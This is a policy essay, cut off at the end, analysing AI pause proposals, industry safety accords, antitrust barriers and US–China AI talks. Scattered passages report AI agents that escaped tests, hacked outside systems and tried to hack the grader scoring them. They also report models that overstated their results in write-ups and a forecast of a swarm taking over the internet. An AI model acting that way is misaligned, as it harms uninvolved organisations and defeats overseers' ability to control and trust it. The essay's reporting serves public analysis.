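If followers learn a lot from the leader, a leader that stops will slow them down too. Gan's model relies on this effect, and there was some evidence for it in autumn 2026. After OpenAI and Anthropic got better at blocking distillation, Z.ai missed the planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the blocks were part of the reason, and that the new chip rule could push the launch into 2027. The Shanghai researchers had warned that relying heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain that model's weakness at hacking.

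This evidence is thin and comes from anonymous sources, and a pause would differ from a block. Unless the paused developers also withdrew or protected their existing models, followers could keep copying them until they had learned what they could. Losing a stronger model to copy would affect followers mainly when they were near the leader's level or above it. A pause by one American company would hardly affect them, because they could learn from its competitors' models.

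The table shows how much the followers' speed matters. It assumes that every American developer pauses for six months, and it gives the remaining lead in months of progress at the normal rate. The half-speed case is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how much followers would slow.

| Chinese lag before the pause | If China keeps its full speed | If China slows to half speed |
|---|---|---|
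| 4 months | US 2 months behind | US 1 month ahead |
| 7 months | US 1 month ahead | US 4 months ahead |

If China started seven months behind, the average lag Epoch found, the United States would still be ahead in both cases, but only barely if China continued at full speed. With the shortest lag on record, the United States would fall behind unless China slowed. Chip controls that hold China back would mean the United States lost less ground by pausing, although their supporters usually defend them as a way to win the race.

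### When AI helps to build AI

These calculations assume steady progress. Amodei says progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could increase the ground a developer loses with each month of a pause.

METR, an independent evaluator, examined the claim using Anthropic's internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

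If the same doubling applied to Epoch's index, which METR did not measure, progress would run at 28 points a year. A rival moving at that speed would gain 14 points during a six-month pause instead of 7, although the paused developer would still be six months behind.

Developers behind the leader have AI assistants too. A developer 8 points behind, Epoch's average gap for open-weight models in 2026, would gain 7 points during a six-month pause at a rate of 14 points a year, and end it 1 point behind. If its assistants made its progress 50% faster, it would gain 10.5 points and end 2.5 points ahead. When nobody pauses, the leader should benefit more from AI assistants because its own are better, so pausing also gives up a chance to extend its lead.

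Epoch's own test in October 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, found much less ability to automate research. Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Even with thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already seen the method.

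The two findings can both be true because METR estimated how fast a company improves when its people use AI, while Epoch tested whether AI could come up with a good research idea on its own. AI that writes code and runs experiments quickly can speed up a laboratory even if its own ideas are poor. Progress would be faster for now, but the supply of human ideas would still limit it. A pausing developer would therefore lose more ground, but the loss would not grow uncontrollably. If models learn to supply the ideas as well, the figures above will be too low.

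New methods, as well as automated research, can accelerate progress. Epoch's trend rose from 6 to 14 points a year when reasoning models arrived, and rivals copied the method within months. A developer may lose more ground than the average suggests if it pauses just before such a change, and less if it pauses just after.

### The compute overhang

Critics of a pause also warn of a compute overhang, a stock of computing power or know-how that builds up during the pause and allows a sudden jump when it ends. Chip factories and data-centre builders might keep working during the pause. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the AI computing capacity that companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, quarterly additions would be 1.6 times as large after six months and six times as large after two years. When the pause ended, developers could train on all the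 accumulated hardware at once, and society would face several years' worth of new AI abilities in one step.

The simplest reply is that a jump of this kind only makes up lost ground. Even if it happened overnight, the dangerous models would arrive no sooner than without a pause, and people would have had extra time to prepare. But they would lose the chance to spot problems early in intermediate models, so problems that might have shown up in a weaker model would first appear in a much stronger one.

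A developer also needs more than hardware. Engineers learn how to train a large model partly by training slightly smaller ones, so a company that skipped several steps would probably hit unfamiliar problems. Companies also have less reason to order chips for training they are not allowed to do. This would slow the build-up of chips only somewhat, because companies still need them to run existing models for customers and can later use many of the same chips for training.

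Governments could design a pause to deal with much of the rest, by limiting new data centres as well as training, or by raising the permitted scale in stages instead of all at once. Know-how is harder to contain because researchers can develop better algorithms on small models throughout a pause, and those algorithms would make the first large run afterwards more productive.

The overhang argument is hard to reconcile with the fear of losing ground, because a developer that can quickly jump back to where it would have been loses its position only temporarily by pausing alone. If it cannot catch up quickly, the overhang is small. A critic can hold both views about different cases, for instance by arguing that a single company would permanently lose customers and staff, whereas a joint pause would end with every company jumping forward together. The overhang is therefore mainly a problem for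 a coordinated pause, and whoever negotiates one needs to plan how it ends.

### What the time could buy

Whether a pause is worth the lost ground depends on how people use the time. Amodei thinks studying the weak models of 2023 for clues about later dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, however, misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He now believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment (making models reliably do what people intend) before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

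The 2023 signatories wanted a pause to be used for developing protocols and audits, which need staff, rules and institutions more than they need powerful models. Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each company, and advocates of a pause can fairly reply that the companies could have started on that in 2023. They can also point out that a six-month pause would have set a developer back 3 index points then and would set it back 7 now. A developer that waits until a pause would be most informative therefore loses more ground by pausing. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause just as the promise was becoming likely to matter.

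Amodei is more convincing about technical research. Nobody in 2023 could have studied a group of AI agents that attacked outside companies, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, because no such agents existed. But his reasoning also implies that a pause becomes less useful to researchers once they have learned what they can from the current models, though further delay may still help legislators and the public to catch up.

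A unilateral pause also could not delay dangerous models by a year or two. If one company stopped while an equal rival continued, they would arrive on the same date as before. If all American companies stopped for a year and Chinese developers, seven months behind, continued at full speed, the delay would be about seven months. Chinese developers would then take the lead and be five months ahead when the Americans restarted. If China slowed to half speed, the delay would be the whole year and the United States would keep a lead of about a month.

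A follower that took the lead might also be less careful. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, and it refused none of them. Users can also strip the safeguards from any open-weight model they run themselves. GLM-5.3, the next version, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser in an offline test by Epoch, for about $1,000 each and without human help. AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models, before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. If only the closed developers stopped, that time would run out, and the next dangerous ability might appear first in a model that anyone could download.

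## What AI companies have agreed to do together

A developer that pauses alone can quickly lose its place to a rival, so executives who favour restraint usually offer it only if their competitors do the same. During 2026 the heads of the leading American companies first answered hypothetical questions about slowing down and later signed a joint document at the White House. Some of them also proposed limits on the speed of AI progress, but the document includes none of those limits.

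### From Davos to "We Must Pace the Frontier"

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, but neither offered a threshold, a date or a way to check. Amodei also doubted that the condition would ever be met. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January, the week after the Davos meeting (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*), he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop.

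Less than eight months later, on 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argues that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He gives two reasons for the change. The first is that recursive self-improvement speeds up progress. He thinks this process could move faster than people can understand and control the results, and that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

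The second reason is the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July. As Amodei describes it, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. Individual agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed, and the swarm tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring its work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries about a later swarm that is just as badly aligned but more capable. He thinks that within six to 12 months, such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation for this forecast.

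Amodei asks every frontier company to behave as if the incident had happened to it. Disclosures from other companies give some support for treating it as an industry problem. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta has disclosed a testing incident of its own. But management may have mattered too. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, a more attentive company might have avoided some of the trouble without slowing down.

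Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. In the first, each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who check whether it is keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this step regardless of what other companies did. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". In the third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

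Only the second step involves rival companies agreeing on how fast they go. Amodei says some of the most useful forms of this coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

### What the rivals said

Amodei's competitors agreed with him almost at once. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, posted "Dario is right". Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company was considering slowing down. A week earlier, OpenAI had delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards. Hassabis also agreed on the day Amodei's essay appeared.

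None of them named a speed or a date. Altman welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, and added that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for "an antitrust exemption or legislation" before starting work on giving people confidence that AI was safe (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). A company can do that work without slowing down. OpenAI did give something up by delaying Astra, but it made that decision alone and before Amodei had published anything.

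### Evaluators with desks in the building

Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November, the only step of the plan that a company has started to carry out. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf objects that the government requires banks to accept supervisors, and that banks listen to them because the fines for not listening are enormous. Evaluators invited in by a company have no such power.

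Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If outside evaluators earn a fifth of that for similar work alongside Anthropic's employees, he expects them to apply for jobs there. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. He thinks the arrangement would be more like Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, than modern bank supervision. Enron, an energy company, collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR, the evaluator Amodei names, has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

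METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic's progress supports part of this criticism, because Anthropic decided which evidence to redact. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, and rivals can't use the redacted evidence to decide whether to slow down.

Karpf's objection is strongest where an evaluator would have to force a company to do something expensive. Even without that power, evaluators could be useful to rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, quick detection can help rivals sustain a slowdown, and an evaluator would only need to report what it saw. A company could still expel the evaluator, but its rivals would notice and draw their own conclusions. Evaluators would also need permission to tell competitors how fast a company was moving, and competitors who exchange such information can get into legal trouble.

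### Why competition law gets in the way

US antitrust law forbids rivals from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn the most blatant kinds, such as price-fixing, whatever the motive. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits for competition. An agreement to improve products more slowly is risky under either approach, because customers get less for their money than if the companies competed.

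Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying US subscribers. According to Huamani, they claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, and that the agreement was made largely on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed the essay. They trace it to the "Pacing the Frontier" statement in July, whose signatories had described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

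The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself for safety, and that companies may ask Congress for regulation or for an exemption. They object only to companies agreeing with each other. To win, they will need to show that the companies made an agreement, and four executives liking the same essay is weak evidence of that. The companies' natural defence is that they never agreed to anything.

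The case also shows a problem with conditional pauses. If one company announces that it will pause training when its rivals do, and the rivals announce the same, they may have coordinated a pause without meeting. A court could well treat the matching promises as an agreement.

Companies that agreed to slow down would probably defend the agreement by arguing that unrestrained competition was dangerous. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978, in a case against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court ruled that the society could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was unreasonable, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

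For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether AI companies that agreed to slow down for safety should get special protection from antitrust law. One expert cited the engineers' case as a reason why officials and judges might not be allowed to weigh safety against lost competition. Most wanted no exemption, and one recalled a "long history" of industries using safety as cover for standards that suppressed competition. The most common view was that existing law could handle genuine safety work, preferably with guidance from the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission. The Chamber does not say how many experts replied, so their answers are only a sample of informed opinion.

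Guidance would help most with the easier kinds of cooperation, such as sharing test methods or warning each other about a dangerous fault, which still let companies develop AI as fast as they like. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Guidance would help less with an agreed limit on the pace of development. The Justice Department can tell companies in a "business review letter" that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but the letter does not stop customers from suing, and customers have already sued.

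To be legally safe, companies that wanted to agree on the pace of development would need Congress to pass an antitrust exemption that covered both the agreement and the talks leading up to it, and that blocked private lawsuits. Lawmakers could limit the exemption to a fixed period and require a public body to approve the terms. The exemption would apply only to American law, and the European Union and the UK have similar rules against agreements between competitors.

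Amodei asked for something smaller, a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Companies later approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline suggests, the administration thought the companies were trying to keep competitors out. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from antitrust laws. Critics of big business were hostile too. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

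Competition law is therefore a real obstacle to a pause that companies arrange among themselves, but it doesn't fully explain their inaction. It doesn't prevent a company from slowing down alone, and it wouldn't apply to a limit that Congress imposed on everyone, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than making a deal. Some executives who cite antitrust as an obstacle have also asked Congress to legislate such a limit.

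### The White House accord

The leading AI companies signed their first joint document of this period, the Accord on Super Intelligence, at the White House on 29 September. Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). President Trump, who brought the companies there, had dismissed calls to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". He now prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for his AI company and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

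The text takes up about a page, with the signatures on another. Mascellino sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not hack into systems or gain access to them in unintended ways.
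2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. The document allows for the measures to become law later.

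The third and fourth layers add to companies' private safety policies by putting the same duties on competitors, some of whom had promised much more than others. The outside auditor resembles Amodei's embedded evaluators, but Amodei wants someone who is there all the time, and the wording as Mascellino reports it would allow an auditor who visits once a year.

Companies face no penalty for ignoring any part of the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. They can apparently choose their own evaluators and need not publish what the evaluators find, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes that the document names no auditors. A company could hire an undemanding auditor, keep the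 report to itself and still say truthfully that it had complied. Outsiders could tell that Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was late because Google had promised to publish something and it was missing. They would have much more trouble spotting a breach of this accord.

The four layers do not limit how fast a company may improve its models. If an auditor finds something alarming, the company must fix the problem but does not have to stop. Trump probably would not have hosted a signing of anything stricter. Basu sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

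Reactions to the accord followed people's existing views of regulation. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called this form of self-regulation a positive step in many ways but said that other questions about governing frontier AI were still unanswered.

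On the day of the signing, OpenAI launched products meant to let AI work longer and more independently. Altman also said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay was a more tangible sacrifice than anything in the accord, but perhaps a bearable one, because OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

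### Proposals for a speed limit

In November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which he names five elements he wants in a law on frontier AI. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also impose "speed limits" to keep AI from taking over the whole job of building its successors, and would pace progress at the frontier. The White House accord partly overlaps with these proposals on risks, audits and evaluators, but it has no legal force and contains nothing like the speed limits or the pacing.

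In the same essay he gives three reasons for thinking a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable": authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology will bring great benefits, and companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded otherwise. This assurance is weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic itself would decide when the condition was met, and in February the company removed a more precise promise to pause from its policy.

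Amodei's first reason is the arms-race objection, which seems to apply to pacing as well as to a pause. If China continues at full speed, the United States would also lose ground by slowing down, only more slowly than if it paused. Amodei would presumably answer that the United States can slow down modestly without losing its lead as long as export controls hold China back, and his plan combines keeping those controls with talks with China. In that case, his distinction between pacing and pausing is a matter of degree and depends on the size of the American lead.

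OpenAI followed with its own proposal on 30 November. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) describes a plan by Altman and Brockman for AI companies to agree on a series of ceilings on how far their systems may exceed human ability. The ceilings would change over time, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before going beyond one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

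They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He raised objections to the measure, but published Anthropic's figures on it and offered to work with OpenAI.

This exchange is the closest that two leading rivals have come in public to negotiating a limit on capability. Both had now accepted the idea of a limit and were arguing about how to measure it. Kaplan's publication of the figures may prove more useful, because a company can release its own numbers without an agreement or an exemption, and rivals can then see roughly where it stands. But the companies had still not set a ceiling or a date, and neither had committed to stopping at a ceiling. An agreed ceiling would also face the same legal difficulty as an agreed speed.

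In the same week, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed another set of joint promises, the ten Dumfries House Principles, which came out of a meeting King Charles had called in Scotland. According to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, the companies committed to a "human-centred approach" to developing and using AI. This commitment is much vaguer than the accord's list of controls and auditors.

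The companies have agreed with each other to have controls, to let auditors check them and to keep talking. No company has yet agreed with a rival on a rate of progress or a halt. Where training or a launch has stopped, as at OpenAI in the summer, one company stopped it for its own reasons. This pattern fits what companies stand to lose under each kind of agreement. An audit takes some money and staff time, and a rival gains little by skipping one, but a company that keeps to an agreed limit on its rate of progress while its rival cheats may lose its position in the market.

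### Whose lead a limit would protect

Many critics think the leading AI companies want limits because limits would protect their lead. Semafor reports that Sacks has accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", that is, of frightening the public to get rules that suit it. Karpf (2026), who has no ties to Sacks, argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned". Karpf thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic.

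Amodei has replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. He points out that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with revenue or spending below a certain level (Fortune, 2026). This is a fair answer for start-ups, but it does not help a large company slightly behind the leader, which would face the same rules.

For such a company, the type of limit matters a great deal. Suppose a leader scores 174 on Epoch AI's capabilities index and a follower scores 169, the top two scores when Claude Fable 5.2 came out. Suppose also that both normally gain 14 points a year. The table compares a rule that halves everyone's rate of progress with a year-long ceiling of 180.

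| Rule | Leader after a year | Follower after a year | Leader's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 188 | 183 | 4.3 months |
| Half speed for all | 181 | 176 | 8.6 months |
| Ceiling of 180 | 180 | 180 | None |

The speed limit leaves the gap at 5 points but doubles the time the follower needs to close it. The ceiling removes the gap, because the leader has to wait while the follower catches up. Critics are therefore right to be suspicious when the leader proposes a uniform speed limit, but they have less reason to suspect a ceiling. OpenAI's version is somewhere in between, because a developer that can prove its safeguards first may move on first, and a large company can afford more safety staff.

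Some of the facts fit the accusation poorly. OpenAI had roughly caught up with Anthropic on the index by the time it made its proposal, so neither company had much of a lead over the other to protect, although both were ahead of most competitors. Musk also endorsed pacing. The government's complaints are hard to reconcile too, since Trump has said that strong regulation would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", while his administration accuses them of trying to shut out competitors.

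Amodei acknowledges a conflict between leading and slowing down. He thinks a company can do more to move others towards safer practices when it is ahead, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. A company that believes leading helps it promote safety has both a safety reason and a commercial reason to stay ahead, and outsiders cannot tell from its proposals which one motivates them.

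Hawley objected to companies colluding under an exemption, Karpf to an industry that regulates itself, and the subscribers in California to private agreements between rivals. All three objections are to companies setting the limit themselves, so they would not apply to a limit that a legislature chose and a public regulator enforced.

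## What governments have agreed and refused

A legislature can make rival companies slow down together without any of them breaking competition law, but its authority ends at the border. A pause that included every leading developer would need several governments to restrain their own companies at once. They could work up to that in stages, first talking about the risks, then warning each other of incidents, then sharing standards for testing, and finally accepting limits on AI development. Each stage would require a government to give up more than the last. By early December 2026 the United States and China were talking, had agreed to set up a warning channel and expected to compare ways of testing models. Neither had accepted a limit on developing AI, and President Trump had said he did not want one.

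### What the United States and China agreed in September

Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, first agreed to hold government talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Relations between the two governments were strained. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) mentions a memo in which Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, alleged "industrial-scale" Chinese theft of the best American AI. The leaders also set up a Board of Trade in Beijing, but it appeared to exclude advanced chips, AI and export controls, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*.

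China and the US held their first session on AI in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own account of the results, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In the American text, the two countries established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" (super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI), with the next exchange by November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced both sides had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text, otherwise almost identical, uses "AI" instead.

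Both texts also announce a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, which some have compared to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz points out that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

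Even a vaguely defined channel could prevent a dangerous mistake. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company that could work out what had happened. If a similar group of models attacked a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might take it for an American military operation. A prompt call from Washington would give them another explanation, though they might not believe it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before such a crisis. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

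A warning channel helps much less with a pause. A government that receives an alert learns that something has gone wrong with a model, but not whether a developer has stopped training or how capable its next model will be. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, rivals can sustain a slowdown only if they learn quickly when one of them speeds up. Neither government has offered the other that kind of information.

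### What came of the November exchange

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described what the Americans hoped to get from the next exchange. He expected the two sides to share "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports, and wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". This would take the countries to the third stage, shared standards, though comparing methods is much easier than adopting the same ones. The plan contained no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

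Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. It isn't clear whether the promised exchange took place as a separate meeting. Neither government appears to have published a date, a list of participants or an agreed text for one. If the exchange consisted of the leaders' own conversation, it was short, since they met for an hour and also discussed farm exports, Iran and the Strait of Hormuz, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

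American and Chinese officials gave different accounts of what the leaders had agreed about AI:

- Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought some minimum guardrails would be good, but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
- Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).
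- In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. It mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions.

The military understanding is the most specific of these. Xi and President Biden set a precedent for it in November 2024, when they agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more than nuclear weapons, but only the American side has described it in public. It limits how armed forces use AI but not how companies develop it, and Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition". Both countries could keep the promise and still train models as fast as their chips allow.

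Trump had become slightly more open to guardrails since the summer. On the morning of the Washington summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also" (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). Two months later he accepted that some guardrails would be good. But BigGo Finance reports that on the day of the Shenzhen meeting he also said he would not allow any strong regulation meant to hold the technology back. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

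### Each side suspects the other of a trick

Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China in the race. After Dario Amodei argued in September that companies must slow down, the Chinese leadership and Chinese-backed media accused him of "fearmongering" to help the United States. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports both reactions and says the language has since cooled. Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) shows that the Chinese tone had softened by 28 September.

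The Chinese suspicion is better founded than Trump's. Amodei wants talks with China, but he also wants to keep the export controls that hold Chinese developers back, and he has warned against letting China become the dominant AI power. A Chinese official could reasonably read his plan as an offer for both countries to slow down while America permanently keeps its lead. Trump's suspicion is harder to understand, because the people he accuses run the American companies that are ahead.

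At the White House, Xi said that the US and China could and should "ensure the development of AI is always under human control". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) read this as a sign that he was somewhat open to setting boundaries, in contrast to Trump. But a government can promise human control without giving up anything. Bessent used almost the same language in New York when he spoke of keeping human judgement "firmly in command". Xi has not said how capable a model may become, or how quickly, before humans lose control of it. He may also mean control by the Communist Party, which would explain why Chinese rules for AI companies are strict about political content.

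The two positions conflict over export controls. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department announced the new restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent defended the American lead as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. Chinese officials complain that the controls constrain their companies. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) say the new restrictions could test the truce between the two countries.

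Both descriptions of the controls can be accurate, because a rule that keeps chips from a careless developer also keeps them from a competitor. The controls make a pause less risky for the United States, but they also give Chinese officials a reason to see any proposed pause as the next step in the same policy, and to build a chip industry that Washington can't restrict. Bessent has noticed few Chinese orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip that China may buy under licence. He attributes this to China's efforts to build its own chips, though he thinks China is "probably many years behind".

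A pause that froze both countries at their current level would preserve the American lead. Chinese leaders have rejected a similar bargain over nuclear weapons. They refuse to join three-way arms-reduction talks because their arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China would probably accept a ceiling somewhat above the best current models more readily, because its developers could keep working until they reached it. Washington could also offer chips in exchange for inspections and limits. Either deal would reduce the American lead, which Trump and Bessent most want to keep.

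Bessent's claim that "the Chinese won't pause" therefore remains untested. Chinese leaders have shown no interest in a pause, but President Trump has not proposed one, and he has made the clearest refusals on record.

### How quickly Washington can stop a model

A government can restrain its own AI companies without an international agreement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the United States did so in June 2026. An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers regained access only on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial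 release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

The episode is strong evidence that governments can stop a leading AI company. Officials kept two of the world's best models off the market for 19 days without a new law or a foreign partner. Pichai said in 2023 that nothing effective could happen without governments, and he was right that they had the power.

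Stopping training would be harder. Customers notice at once when a product disappears, but people outside a company cannot easily see whether it is running a large training job. The 30 days of early access would also come after the company had done most of the training. Employees could keep using an unreleased model to build the next one, which matters more as AI does a larger share of the research.

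The June order was also a poor model for a pause because it applied to only one company. Anthropic lost almost three weeks of sales of its best products while its rivals kept selling, a disadvantage that a general rule would have avoided. The terms were unclear too. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that the government was still withholding details in early November. Chinese officials could hardly stop their own developers in return for American restraint if they could not read the rules or predict when Washington would use them.

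### What Congress could require

Members of Congress have proposed giving the government clearer powers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a fourth, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which goes much further. None of the four had become law by early December.

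| Proposal | Main provisions | Would it limit the pace of development? |
|---|---|---|
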